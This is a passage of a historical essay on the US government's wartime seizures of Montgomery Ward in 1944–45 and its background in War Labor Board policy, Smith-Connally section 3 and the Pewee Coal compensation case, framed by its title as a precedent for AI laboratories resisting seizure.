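# How Montgomery Ward and the Steel Companies Resisted Government Seizure, 1944–1952, and What It Implies for AI Laboratories

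## How the US government seized companies in the 1940s and 1950s

In April 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the Chicago properties of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company, and soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government returned the properties within two weeks, took over Montgomery Ward operations in several cities that December, and kept them until October 1945. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel executives ran the mills for the government under protest while their companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ended the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Montgomery Ward and the steel companies both resisted federal takeover and fought it in court, so their cases are a natural place to look for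 evidence of how an AI laboratory might fare if it did the same.

### What a seizure was

In a seizure, the government temporarily took possession and control of a business while its owners kept title. Unlike nationalization, a seizure transferred no shares, and everyone expected the owners to get the business back.

The standard executive order gave a named official broad powers over a seized company. He could run the plant in any way he thought necessary for the war, exercise the company's contract rights, hire workers and sell the products (order reproduced in Willcox and Landis, *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, 1948). The official was usually the Secretary of War or of the Navy, though the Secretary of the Interior took the coal mines and the Secretary of Commerce took Montgomery Ward the first time. But Willcox and Landis concluded that in practice a wartime seizure was usually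 "little more than a formal gesture", enough to bluff or cajole employers and workers into carrying on.

When Roosevelt seized most of the nation's coal mines in May 1943, the government had the American flag flown at every mine, put up placards reading "United States Property!" and required mine officials to agree to act as its agents. At one small operator, the Pewee Coal Company, it appointed the company's own president as operating manager to run the business on its behalf. The U.S. Court of Claims recorded in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950) that he was told to keep mining and selling coal as before unless he heard otherwise. Truman's 1952 steel order also told company managements to continue their functions and handle money in their companies' own names, and it let the companies keep paying dividends.

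The government sometimes took control away from a company's managers. Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to his opinion in the steel case a table of every presidential seizure he could document, including eight from the World War II period that were unrelated to labor disputes. The usual grounds were bad management, late deliveries or excessive prices. In all eight, the government either replaced the management or put its own people or a contractor in charge of the plant. Its practice of leaving managers in charge during labor disputes seems to have depended on their being able and willing to keep the plant running.

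### The War Labor Board and the two terms employers hated

Most wartime seizures grew out of an agreement that union and industry leaders made after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. There would be no strikes or lockouts (in which an employer shuts workers out to put pressure on them) for the rest of the war, and both sides would take unresolved disputes to a new federal board and accept its decisions. Roosevelt created this board, the National War Labor Board, by executive order on January 12, 1942. Its twelve members, four each from industry, labor and the public, set wages, hours and other contract terms when bargaining and federal conciliation had failed. The board received more than 20,000 disputes during the war.

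The Board could not enforce its own orders. If a company or a union refused one, the Board could ultimately only refer the case to the White House, where the president's last resort was seizure. Chalmers and Derber (1950), in *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization*, judged that the system relied mainly on consent, but that seizing the few plants where one side refused was essential to stop refusals from spreading. Both men had held posts under the Board, so they were partly judging their own work. Their reasoning is still sound, because a company that could ignore the Board without consequence would have given every other company a reason to do the same.

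The orders that employers fought hardest often concerned the union's standing more than pay. Unions wanted a closed shop, in which a company hires only union members, or something close to it, while many employers wanted no such rule. In 1942 the Board settled on a compromise called maintenance of membership. Workers didn't have to join the union, but those who belonged to it had to remain members for the length of the contract. From June 1942 the Board added a fifteen-day window in which members could leave before this requirement bound them. The compromise often came with the check-off, under which the employer deducted union dues from wages and passed them to the union.

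Companies were willing to risk seizure over this partly because unions were so new. Federal law had protected the right to organize for only a few years, and unions represented less than a third of workers outside agriculture. Many employers, as Chalmers and Derber put it, saw a union as a nuisance "to be tolerated at best". Until price controls came in, a company could often recover the cost of a raise by charging more. Maintenance of membership cost little, but an employer might mind it more than a raise, because it guaranteed that a union that might otherwise have withered would keep its members for the length of the contract. The check-off made the company's payroll office collect the union's dues. An employer who hoped to be rid of the union after the war had good reason to resist both, and one who thought union membership should be a worker's free choice from month to month could also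 object on principle.

### Section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act

Before mid-1943, Roosevelt's orders seizing businesses in labor disputes, including the coal mines, cited no specific statute as authority. Frankfurter, however, counted three of Roosevelt's twelve seizures of all kinds in that period as sanctioned by existing law. Nearly 500,000 miners struck in the spring of 1943, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, and Congress responded with the War Labor Disputes Act, or Smith-Connally Act. Roosevelt vetoed it on June 25, 1943, arguing that it would stir up labor unrest, and both houses overrode him the same day.

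A 1940 law already let the president seize a plant whose owner refused to fill a government order. Section 3 of the new Act (U.S. Congress, 1943) extended that power to labor disputes. It covered any plant, mine or facility equipped for "the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles that might be required for the war effort or useful to it. Almost anything a factory can make fits that description of the articles, but the list of activities is narrower, and in the Montgomery Ward case the courts later disagreed about whether a retailer engaged in "production."

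Before acting, the president had to investigate, and then find and proclaim that:

- a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted the plant's operation;
- the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort;
- seizure was necessary to keep the plant operating in the interest of the war effort.

The government had to return a seized plant within sixty days after production recovered to its earlier level, but the government itself usually decided when that had happened. A typical order, *Executive Order 9473* (Roosevelt, 1944), left the decision to the Secretary of War. Some plants stayed in government hands for more than a year.

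Under sections 4 and 5, the existing terms of work stayed in force in a seized plant, but the agency in charge or a majority of the employees could ask the War Labor Board to change them. Once the president approved a change, the agency had to apply it. The government could therefore take possession of a plant whose owner had refused maintenance of membership and then introduce maintenance of membership there.

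Section 6 made it a crime to interfere with a seized plant. It prohibited anyone from inducing, encouraging or conspiring with others to interrupt the plant's operation by a strike, lockout, slowdown or other means. It also prohibited directing such a stoppage or funding it, including by paying strike benefits. The maximum penalty for a willful violation was a $5,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. However, no individual broke the law merely by ceasing work or refusing to accept employment. On its face, the section applied to managers as much as to union officers, so an executive risked prison for organizing a shutdown but not for simply resigning.

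### How many seizures there were

The US government seized companies about fifty times over labor disputes between mid-1941 and the Japanese surrender in August 1945. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) puts the number at "more than four dozen". Frankfurter's table for the U.S. Supreme Court lists 51: three before Pearl Harbor, five more before the War Labor Disputes Act, and 43 from then until the surrender. Nine more seizures took place by the end of 1946, for a total of 60.

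Other totals differ because they cover different dates and count seizures differently. One entry in Frankfurter's table may be a single machine shop or most of the coal mines in the country, and two coal orders from the spring of 1945 could be counted as one. The Independent Institute counts 28 seizures under Truman between April 1945 and August 1946, while Frankfurter counts 25, probably because Frankfurter sometimes put several orders under one heading. Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (1967) lists 71, but that total includes other periods.

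Frankfurter's table lists no work stoppage in nine of the 43 seizures between the Act and the surrender, although Waxman and Weitzman report a strike in one of the nine, the first Montgomery Ward seizure. In six of the nine, the government went on to impose maintenance of membership or some other change in the union's status, which suggests that the employer's refusal, rather than a walkout, had led to the seizure.

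The government introduced maintenance of membership in twelve of the 43 seizures, which shows that it could put its terms into effect while it held a plant. In eight of the twelve, the term applied only until the seizure ended.

Seizure worked against strikers mainly by persuasion. Willcox and Landis quote Edwin Witte, a labor scholar of the time, who found that wartime strikers always went back to work once the government took over, except for the anthracite miners in 1945. The law did not compel strikers to return, and the outcome was often in doubt until the last minute.

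### What had changed by 1952

The power to seize plants under section 3 of the Act ended when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946. The power to keep operating plants already seized ended six months later.

Congress then chose not to renew the seizure power. Instead, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let the president delay a strike that threatened the nation's health or safety. He could appoint a board of inquiry and ask a federal court for an injunction to keep workers on the job for up to 80 days during mediation. Near the end of that time, the employees voted by secret ballot on the employer's final offer. If they rejected it, the union was free to strike, and the president could only take the matter to Congress.

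During that debate, the House considered an amendment that would have let the president seize an industry when public health and security required it. Members voted it down by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft, one of the Act's two namesakes, said that Congress could pass an emergency law if a real emergency came, and that eighty days would be enough time to consider one.

Some seizure statutes survived. A 1916 law covered transport in wartime, and the government had seized the railroads under it in August 1950 and still held them when Truman took the steel mills. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 covered plants that failed to fill a compulsory government order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government requisition property for defense, but by a procedure that Truman's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the steel crisis.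 None of these laws fitted a steel strike over wages. Truman therefore had to claim inherent power, which a president draws directly from the Constitution without a statute, whereas Roosevelt by 1944 could point to an act of Congress.

### Who paid for the losses

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government takes a business for a few months, compensation is usually the reasonable value of its use. This measure does not settle who bears the loss if the business loses money while the government holds it.

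The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). Pewee had lost $36,128.96 between May and October 1943, while the government held its mine, and sought the full amount. The Court of Claims awarded $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation, mainly higher wages under a War Labor Board decision. Only the government appealed, and it lost by five votes to four.

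All nine justices agreed that there had been a real taking. The flags, placards and formal proclamations counted against the government, because it had told the miners they were digging coal for the United States and could hardly then argue in court that the seizure was a sham.

The justices split over compensation. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of them, reasoned that when the government takes over a business it becomes the proprietor and, unless the parties agree otherwise, collects the profits and bears the losses, even if the owner would have lost more on his own. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote on much narrower grounds. He feared the cost of Black's rule when the government took over railroads or mines that had been losing money for years, and he would have made the government pay only for losses that its own acts had caused. The four dissenters thought Pewee had shown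 no loss that called for compensation.

Since Black's view had only four votes, the safest reading of *Pewee* is Reed's, under which an owner could count on recovering the extra costs caused by the government's actions but not the losses the business would have suffered anyway. Pewee itself had to absorb nearly $34,000 of those losses. An owner might not recover even the extra costs if the seizure was illegal. Black noted in the steel case a year later that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether the Court of Claims could award anything for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

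## April 1944: soldiers carry Montgomery Ward's chairman out

Montgomery Ward was an unlikely company for the government to seize in the name of war production. In 1943 it employed 78,000 people and sold goods to 30 million customers by mail and through some 600 stores. Only Sears, Roebuck did more mail-order business. American farmers bought a fifth of their manufactured products from Montgomery Ward, according to Waxman and Weitzman.

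The company had also promoted itself as essential to the war effort. It had asked for and received tens of thousands of priority ratings from the War Production Board, the federal agency that allocated scarce materials. Four of its factories made farm machinery, and one division made carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft, according to the War Labor Board's chairman, William Davis. The future vice president Hubert Humphrey (1944) quoted Davis in *Montgomery Ward Case*, a radio talk that took the government's side.

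Sewell Avery, the 69-year-old chairman, had come from the gypsum business in 1931 to rescue Montgomery Ward from heavy losses, and had made it profitable again. He detested unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. By Humphrey's account, the courts had ordered the company in 1941 to reinstate five workers it had illegally fired for union activity, and had since twice ordered it to stop breaking wartime price ceilings. Attorney General Francis Biddle, who ordered Avery's removal, later called him "a shrewd and thoroughly reactionary individualist" in a memoir excerpted in American Heritage's *The Perils Of An Attorney General* (2026).

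### Avery obeys in 1942 and refuses in 1944

In early 1942 workers at the company's Chicago plant voted for a union in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), one of the country's two big labor federations. The War Labor Board ordered the company to sign a contract that included maintenance of membership. Avery considered that clause a closed shop in disguise and said he would sign only if the president personally ordered it. Roosevelt had to give the order twice. The company then announced that it would "respectfully obey", as TIME later recalled, and Avery signed in December. He spent about $400,000 on full-page newspaper advertisements to tell the public he was signing under duress. Roger Lapham, a shipping executive who represented industry on the Board, called Avery's statement "a lot of half-truths".

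When the contract ran out in December 1943, Avery refused to renew it, saying the union no longer represented a majority of the workers. The union replied that it had collected 10,000 membership cards during the year, although only about 4,000 workers were eligible to join at any one time. With that much turnover, neither side could have been sure whether the union had a majority without a new vote. In January 1944 the Board ordered a vote and told the company to extend the old contract until then.

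Montgomery Ward refused that too. Its lawyers argued that the War Labor Disputes Act gave the Board power only over disputes that might substantially interfere with the war effort, and that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war. TIME reported that one company official asked, "What power has the President over a retail store?" The company was meanwhile suing the union's newspaper for $1 million over some 350 stories it called libelous.

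Avery had therefore obeyed in 1942, when Roosevelt had no statute for seizing a plant over a labor dispute, and refused in 1944, when Roosevelt had one. The statute itself may partly explain why, because a company that mostly bought and resold goods could argue that section 3 did not cover it. Avery also had a better public case in 1944, because he could say he was refusing to deal with a union his workers no longer wanted.

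### The strike and the seizure order

The union walked out on April 12, 1944, despite organized labor's wartime promise not to strike. TIME thought the union was as annoyed with the Board, for failing to make the company comply, as with the company itself. The union claimed that 4,500 of the 5,500 eligible workers had joined, while the Associated Press called the number undetermined.

The strike became harder for a mail-order business to withstand when truck drivers in the Teamsters, a union in the rival American Federation of Labor, refused to pick up goods from the stores or deliver to them. The Post Office withdrew thirty clerks who normally handled the company's outgoing orders because they had nothing to do. The dispute spread to the company's Kansas City plant and threatened to reach Detroit.

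Roosevelt gave his own account of what happened next. The Board reported again that the company had not complied, and Biddle advised that the government could lawfully take possession. Roosevelt then telegraphed both sides. He promised an election within thirty days, asked the company to extend the contract until then, and called on the strikers to return to work. The strikers went back, but the company still refused to extend the contract.

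The strike was therefore over before the government moved in, which is probably why Frankfurter's table shows no stoppage for this seizure. This was a problem for Roosevelt, because section 3 let him act only if a labor disturbance had interrupted a plant's operation. On April 25, Roosevelt (1944) proclaimed in *Executive Order 9438* that there were "existing and threatened interruptions", blamed them on the company's failure to obey the Board, and added that the disturbances threatened other plants. The order followed section 3's wording closely but did not name the Act, relying instead on the Constitution and the laws in general.

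The order directed Jesse Jones, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over the company's mail-order house, retail store and warehouse in Chicago and run them on the terms the Board had set. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had not wanted soldiers involved. Biddle recalled him pleading that the army "must not be sent to act as clerks" selling women's underwear. Stimson's objection may explain why Roosevelt gave the job to the Commerce Department. The army was still drawn in, because the order also required Stimson to provide any help Jones needed.

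### April 26: three visits to Avery's office

Jones stayed in Washington, and his undersecretary, Wayne Taylor, went to see Avery. The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944) printed a United Press report on the day's events.

Taylor first visited Avery shortly before noon. Avery greeted him with a handshake, which a photographer captured, according to *Thursday, April 27, 1944*, a modern digest of that day's Charlotte News. But Avery told him that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president or the Commerce Department any right to take the property. Taylor left and consulted Jones by telephone.

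He came back with nine federal marshals. Avery refused again and challenged the marshals' right, as civil officers, to remove him by force. Taylor's party then asked the army for troops.

About an hour later, three truckloads of military police arrived from Camp Skokie Valley with rifles and small machine guns. Soldiers with fixed bayonets guarded the entrance while a squad went up to Avery's office. Taylor read him the president's order again, and the lieutenant in charge told him the army had taken possession. Avery said he did not recognize the army's authority but would leave the building, and he went out by a rear exit.

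The United Press reported that Avery had bowed to the order. It also reported a belief that the company had deliberately forced the government to act, to show a court a complete record of its refusal to consent. Avery's other conduct fits that explanation. The Henderson Daily Dispatch (1944) reported that he had already telegraphed Roosevelt that a seizure would be unconstitutional. He then held out until soldiers came, but did not make them touch him.

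### April 27: "Take him out!"

Avery returned to his office the next morning, shortly before ten. Biddle, who had flown to Chicago, was there with Taylor. By Biddle's account, he asked Avery to cooperate and to let government bookkeepers have the company's books so they could open a new set for the period of federal control. Taylor suggested that Avery call his staff together and ask them to cooperate. Avery refused all of it. He said he was the boss and would tell the staff to do the opposite.

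Biddle turned to Taylor and said, "Take him out!" Taylor, who was formally in charge of the seized property, told the soldiers' commander to remove Avery "on advice of counsel". Two soldiers gripped each other's wrists to make a seat, picked Avery up and carried him to the elevator, while their officer kept apologizing. They set him down outside near his car. He bowed to the crowd, and his chauffeur drove him away.

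Later accounts disagree about what Avery said and when. Biddle remembered him saying "To hell with the government" before the order to remove him and "You New Dealer!" just after it. Waxman and Weitzman place both remarks during the removal. The American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* adds "I want none of your damned advice". The Associated Press story in that afternoon's Henderson paper quoted none of these lines. Biddle was in the room, but he was Avery's opponent and published his memoir eighteen years later. The evidence for Avery's refusals is stronger, because Biddle described them to reporters the same morning.

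The American Heritage Center also describes the two men who carried Avery as National Guardsmen. But that day's Henderson Daily Dispatch identified them as soldiers from the army detail that had seized the plant, and the United Press had reported the day before that the detail came from an army camp.

### Biddle's two legal grounds

Biddle dated his legal opinion April 22, and the government released it on the day of the seizure. He gave two grounds and argued that either was enough.

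His first ground was section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act. He argued that Montgomery Ward made or distributed goods the war economy needed, that the country's farms depended on its supplies, and that a long strike in Chicago could set off others elsewhere. The government had recognized the company's importance by granting its requests for priority ratings on scarce materials, so Avery could hardly call it inessential when the government gave him an order.

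Biddle had a fair point about Avery's consistency, but section 3 covered only manufacture, production and mining, not every important company, and he concluded that it applied without examining that limit. His best evidence was that Montgomery Ward made aircraft parts. But the Hummer Manufacturing Company made those parts for it in Springfield, Illinois, and Roosevelt was seizing a mail-order house, a store and a warehouse in Chicago.

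Biddle's second ground needed no statute because it relied on the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president, makes him commander in chief, and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Biddle argued that in wartime these powers together allowed "reasonable steps" to prevent nationwide labor disturbances that threatened to interfere seriously with the war. He thought this held even if a disturbance might affect civilian goods first, because a modern war required "a healthy, orderly, and stable civilian economy".

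This second argument avoided the question of whether a retailer engaged in production, but it gave the president far more power. Biddle limited it to wartime and to national threats, but if a strike at one retailer could count as such a threat because it might spread, few large businesses would have been safe from seizure. Some members of Congress attacked the opinion for being so broad, and Truman's lawyers made the argument again in 1952.

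### The company under occupation

Biddle said he wanted Montgomery Ward's business to continue without interruption, with the company's own staff running it. Taylor described the soldiers as a token force, there only to emphasize that the United States had taken charge. They put up placards bearing Jones's signature, patrolled the administration building and kept reporters out.

The strikers had already returned to work, but senior managers would not cooperate. The treasurer, Harold Pearson, refused to turn over the books. Two company lawyers who were present when the soldiers removed Avery also declined to help. An unnamed company spokesman told the Associated Press that management did not recognize the seizure. Taylor admitted on April 27 that he had so far been unable to get Avery and his staff to cooperate.

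Waxman and Weitzman report that Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. The soldiers could keep him out of a building, but to cut him off from the business, the government would have had to replace the managers who followed his instructions or persuade them to stop. The American Heritage Center says the Commerce Department ran the company only "nominally".

Avery also kept his position as chairman. On April 28, the day after soldiers carried him out, a record number of shareholders at the annual meeting gave him a long ovation and re-elected him and the other twelve directors. Some booed, but a resolution expressing "full confidence" in his management passed on a voice vote with only one or two objections, according to the Wilmington Morning Star (1944). The shareholders still owned the company after the seizure, so they could still choose its leaders.

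### The reaction in Congress and the country

Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of Avery, arms folded, held by two soldiers. Biddle wrote in the American Heritage excerpt that this image won Avery more public support than any debate over who was right. In a Gallup poll released on May 6, about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake.

It was an election year, and Congress reacted quickly. On April 28 critics asked whether the government would take over hamburger stands next, and one Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler". Pat McCarran, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had already sent an investigator to Chicago. The House Rules Committee approved a resolution for an inquiry by a single vote, but the full House passed it on May 5 by 300 to 60. Humphrey protested that nobody had complained when Roosevelt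 used the same authority against the coal miners' leader, John L. Lewis.

The administration defended itself before the House committee in late May. Davis testified that his Board had to act or admit that 15.5 million people in various industries "would be free to strike" (Spokane Weekly Chronicle, *War Labor Head Explains Ward Plant Seizure*, 1944). Biddle said that Roosevelt would have "risked disaster" by not ordering the seizure, and that using troops had probably avoided violence (Oregon Statesman, 1944).

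Davis had the stronger argument, because unions at other retailers would have had little reason to obey a Board that Montgomery Ward could ignore. Biddle's claim about violence is harder to judge, since the strikers had gone back to work before any troops arrived. The House committee's majority report avoided the constitutional question, and a Senate subcommittee later issued a scathing report.

### The election and the return of the property

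The government had also asked a federal court in Chicago to forbid the company's managers from interfering with the seizure. Before the judge ruled, the employees voted "overwhelmingly" for the CIO union, according to *Tuesday, May 2, 1944*, another digest of the Charlotte News. Jones returned the property on May 9, thirteen days after Taylor took possession.

The vote removed Avery's stated reason for refusing to deal with the union, but it did not settle the dispute over maintenance of membership. Once the government had left the Chicago plant, it could enforce the Board's terms there only by seizing the plant again.

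Carrying Avery out seems to have contributed little to this result. Roosevelt had promised the election before he ordered the seizure, and the strikers had already gone back to work. The seizure may have helped by keeping them at work until the vote, since the company's refusal to extend the contract could have set off another walkout. But the government had taken possession of the building the day before it removed Avery, without using force on him, and removing him got it neither the company's books nor its managers' cooperation. The removal also made him a sympathetic figure.

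Biddle later regretted how he had handled the seizure. He still thought it essential to the war effort, but he called it "unnecessarily melodramatic" and accepted some of the blame. When the army returned to seize the company that December, TIME's *LABOR* column remarked that the army had learned to subdue Avery "by envelopment, not frontal attack".

In May 1944 the government also seized the Hummer plant in Springfield. TIME reported that, as in Chicago, the reason was Montgomery Ward's refusal to obey a Board order calling for maintenance of membership. Hummer had only 525 employees, but it made propellers and carburetors, so the government did not have to argue about whether it engaged in production. This time Roosevelt assigned the seizure to the War Department, which was still running the plant in December when he ordered the second, much larger seizure of Montgomery Ward.

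## December 1944 to October 1945: the Army runs Montgomery Ward and the courts divide

After the government returned the Chicago properties in May 1944, Montgomery Ward kept refusing War Labor Board orders in other cities. In a December statement published by The American Presidency Project, Roosevelt complained that the company had for more than a year rejected decisions covering ten of its retail stores. Four of the stores were in the Detroit area, which he called the heart of war production. He said even the Board's industry members had voted for the findings against the company.

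In December the CIO union struck the Detroit stores. The walkout lasted nearly three weeks and spread to Chicago and Kansas City, according to Preis (1945), *Roosevelt's "Seizure" Order Halts Spreading Ward Strikes*, published in The Militant, a Trotskyist weekly hostile to Avery and nearly as distrustful of Roosevelt. The government worried more about Detroit's war plants than about the stores. *Properties Seized*, a dispatch on Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, reported that CIO unions threatened a general strike of war workers there unless the government backed the Board, and that some fifty unidentified rioters wrecked the company's Dearborn store the day before the Army moved in. The United Auto Workers was also about to vote on whether to keep its wartime promise not to strike. William Davis, the Board's chairman, said the danger to that promise was his main reason for advising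 a seizure.

Unlike in April, Roosevelt now had a strike in progress and a more believable link between that strike and the war. But section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act also required the seized plant to be equipped for manufacture, production or mining, and a department store in Detroit met that requirement no better than one in Chicago.

Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9508 on December 27, directing the Secretary of War to take over and run Montgomery Ward properties in nine places. Judge Philip Sullivan, who heard the case, listed them in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945) as Chicago; Detroit, Dearborn and Royal Oak in Michigan; Jamaica, New York; St. Paul; Denver; San Rafael, California; and Portland, Oregon. Newspapers wrote of seven cities, probably because they counted Dearborn and Royal Oak as part of Detroit. By late January the Army held ten retail stores, three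 mail-order houses and three warehouses. The order covered none of the company's three factories, though the Army had been running one of them, the Hummer plant, since May.

### General Byron leaves Avery at his desk

Major General Joseph Byron took charge for the Army on December 28. He served Avery the order in Avery's private office, and the two shook hands, according to The Abilene Reporter-News (1944). Avery then refused to turn over the business, and the government began seeking a court injunction, as the Daily Kansan's *Army Is Ordered To Seize Seven M. Ward Plants* (1944) reported that day. This time nobody carried him out. Preis quoted Avery as saying "I'm still in charge" and Biddle as calling him "perfectly harmless".

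Byron explained the arrangement in a statement a few days later, according to a United Press story in The Bend Bulletin, *U.S. Takes Over More Properties Of Ward Firm* (1945). He had taken possession of the Chicago head office because the company ran part of the seized stores' business from there. But the company also used those offices to run more than 850 other stores, mail-order houses and plants, which Roosevelt had not ordered him to take. He therefore let company officials come and go and use the building for the rest of their business.

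The Army and the management it had displaced now worked in the same headquarters, each running part of the company. This suited both sides fairly well, because Byron avoided a second newspaper photograph of two soldiers carrying Avery, and Avery kept control of about 98 percent of his stores. The arrangement also fit the legal position, since evicting Avery from his office would have interfered with hundreds of properties that the order did not cover.

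Avery and the other company representatives would not run the seized properties under Byron's direction. They turned down the arrangement that the president of the Pewee Coal Company had accepted in 1943, when he became operating manager of his own mine. Byron said their refusal obliged him to put his own operating staff into every seized property, including officers with long experience in merchandising. He instructed these officers to:

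- replace any employee who refused to carry out their instructions;
- handle the money coming in and going out;
- examine the books, records and payrolls;
- apply the Board's wage increases, including back pay;
- deal with the unions so that the Board's orders took effect.

In April the company's treasurer had refused to hand over the books. Byron planned for his officers to go through the records in the stores and take charge of the cash themselves, so a refusal by head office would slow them down but not stop them. The Army therefore needed people who could keep a retailer's accounts.

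### The pressure on managers

Byron also threatened uncooperative staff. He asked the Justice Department for "appropriate steps", including an FBI investigation, and gave instructions meant to get employees reclassified under the draft if the Army replaced them for refusing orders.

The draft was probably the more serious threat. Section 6 of the War Labor Disputes Act spared anyone who merely stopped working, so a manager who did nothing was hard to prosecute. But if he was of military age and had a deferment, the government could try to take it away. Byron was using the draft law to penalize conduct that the Act had deliberately left legal. Avery, at 70, was too old to be drafted, but some of the younger men who followed his instructions may have had good reason to worry.

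Byron's instructions alone do not show how many managers he replaced, but he had few people to replace them with. TIME counted 75 officers, 50 enlisted men and members of the Women's Army Corps, and 15 civilians. That was about nine people for each of the sixteen properties, three of which were mail-order houses. A team that small could take over a store's management and cash office but could not also serve customers and pack orders, so most of the ordinary staff must have kept working.

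The strike ended, as strikes had in other wartime seizures. How well the stores ran is harder to say, because most of the early evidence comes from people trying to win a case. By January 10 the company had filed 84 affidavits. Witnesses in the newest ones swore that the Army was inefficient, that morale had fallen and that some customers had gone elsewhere, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Patronage Lost, Say Ward Firms* (1945). At the end of the occupation, TIME wrote that the Army had run the stores well enough to leave even Avery little to complain about. One company official told the magazine he doubted that anyone had "bought or stopped buying because the Army was in". His remark counts against the company's affidavits, since he had no obvious reason to flatter the Army.

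Montgomery Ward may also have moved business out of the Army's reach. Donald Montgomery, an official of the auto workers' union, complained to the federal price control agency that the company had shifted Chicago customers' orders to its mail-order houses in Kansas City, St. Paul and Fort Worth, which charged them as much as 10 percent more. His complaint was about prices, but the Army held the Chicago house and not those in Kansas City or Fort Worth, so any orders that moved there during the seizure took revenue away from the Army. The evidence is thin because it comes from a union opponent, the company may have begun shifting orders during the strike, and St. Paul was itself one of the seized cities. Still, a company with nine mail-order houses could easily shift orders between them, and a government that had seized only three would have found it hard to prevent.

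### What the Army did with the Board's orders

The Board had ordered maintenance of membership, the check-off, higher wages and back pay. Preis wrote that the lowest-paid workers in the dispute would go from 39 to 46 cents an hour, a rise Avery had already agreed to under pressure from the strike. In a statement printed beside the United Press story in the Bend Bulletin, the company denied that pay was the issue. It said it paid as much as its local competitors or more, and objected only when the Board demanded substantially more than those competitors paid. It also repeated Avery's complaint that maintenance of membership was a closed shop.

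Back pay was more difficult. Roosevelt's order let the Army pay wages only out of the seized stores' current revenue, according to Preis, who saw little chance that the Detroit workers would ever receive the roughly $500,000 they were due. His doubt was justified, because their back pay now depended on whether the Army could make money in stores that had just been through a strike, while management wanted it to fail.

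The sources disagree about when the union terms took effect. TIME reported that the Army put the Board's order into effect when it took over. *Trade Union Notes* (Keller, 1945), another column in The Militant, reported that the officers did not announce until June 1945, after the government won its appeal, that they would "finally" apply the Board's orders. Perhaps the Army introduced some terms early and held back others, especially the back pay, while the legality of the seizure was in doubt. If so, the company's lawsuit delayed those terms by several months.

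Keller put the back pay at $1,342,000. The company asked for a stay until the Supreme Court could act, arguing that paying the money would do it irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not repair. Keller found this absurd, because the company had just reported quarterly profits of $4,767,955 after tax, up from $3,439,324 a year before. But even a rich company had a reasonable argument for waiting, because once the Army had paid thousands of workers, many of whom would soon leave, the company could hardly have recovered the money from them if it won its case.

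### Who paid for the occupation

When the Army ended its occupation in October 1945, it said it had paid out $1.2 million more than it had taken in. The trading loss may have been smaller than this cash shortfall. Some of the money seems to have gone into inventory, since TIME reported that the company was well pleased with how the Army had stocked up for Christmas.

The company gave the Army a check for $719,320. It kept the other $480,680 as compensation for damage during the occupation, citing lost goodwill, extra recordkeeping and the wage raises. The goodwill claim looks weak because the company's own official said the Army had made no difference to customers. The wage raises, however, were a real cost that the government had imposed.

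The government had also spent about $450,000 on the occupation itself, mostly on pay and living expenses for the people who ran it. Montgomery Ward did not intend to pay that either. If the government never recovered either amount, holding the properties for almost ten months cost it about $930,000.

TIME doubted that the Army could ever have broken even with only ten of the company's 640 stores. Whatever the reason, the result gave Montgomery Ward a practical advantage. It owed the government money when the seizure ended, so it subtracted its damages from the bill instead of suing for them. The government then had to decide whether $480,680 was worth a lawsuit against a company plainly willing to fight one. The Pewee Coal Company, by contrast, had to sue for the cost of its raises and did not win in the Supreme Court until 1951.

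### Avery cancels the union terms and keeps the raises

Major General David McCoach Jr., by then in charge, walked into Avery's office, held out his hand and told him the Army was returning the property. Avery beamed and shook McCoach's hand, then promptly cancelled maintenance of membership and the check-off.

The Army's raises survived, as Avery announced that he would not cut anyone's pay. TIME judged that only the employees who received those raises had gained anything. It put the outstanding back pay at $800,000 and said it was still undecided whether the company would have to pay it. The Army had hoped to pay it out of the stores' earnings, but the stores never earned enough.

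Like many wartime employers, Avery objected more to the union's standing than to the raises. He had accepted the 46-cent rate during the strike, and cutting wages would have given the union a good reason to walk out again. Dropping the check-off weakened the union just as the Army left. The union was again in its original position and ready to strike.

A War Department official told TIME that the company would have dropped both terms whenever the Army left, even if it had stayed "until the Second Coming". He added, "We haven't accomplished a damned thing." That judgment is too harsh if the purpose was the one Roosevelt gave in December 1944. The seizure ended strikes that had threatened to spread to Detroit's war plants while the Army was fighting in the Ardennes and the Philippines. But it failed to make Montgomery Ward accept a union, because nothing bound the company to the terms once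 the soldiers had left.

### Two earlier lawsuits settle nothing

While the Army ran the stores, lawyers argued over whether the seizure was legal. An earlier case had ended without settling the question. The government had requested an injunction in April 1944, but it gave up the property while the judge was still considering the request, and according to Sullivan the court then dismissed the case.

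Montgomery Ward had meanwhile sued the War Labor Board in Washington. In his June 1944 oral opinion in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. National War Labor Board*, Goldsborough (1944) said he had not felt it necessary to think about the president's right to seize property in a national emergency. He was mainly concerned with Executive Order 9370, an August 1943 order that allowed the government to withhold priorities and contracts from employers who defied the Board. Montgomery Ward relied on such priorities, but Goldsborough indicated that the emergency was reason enough to refuse a preliminary injunction, which would have protected the company while the case went on.

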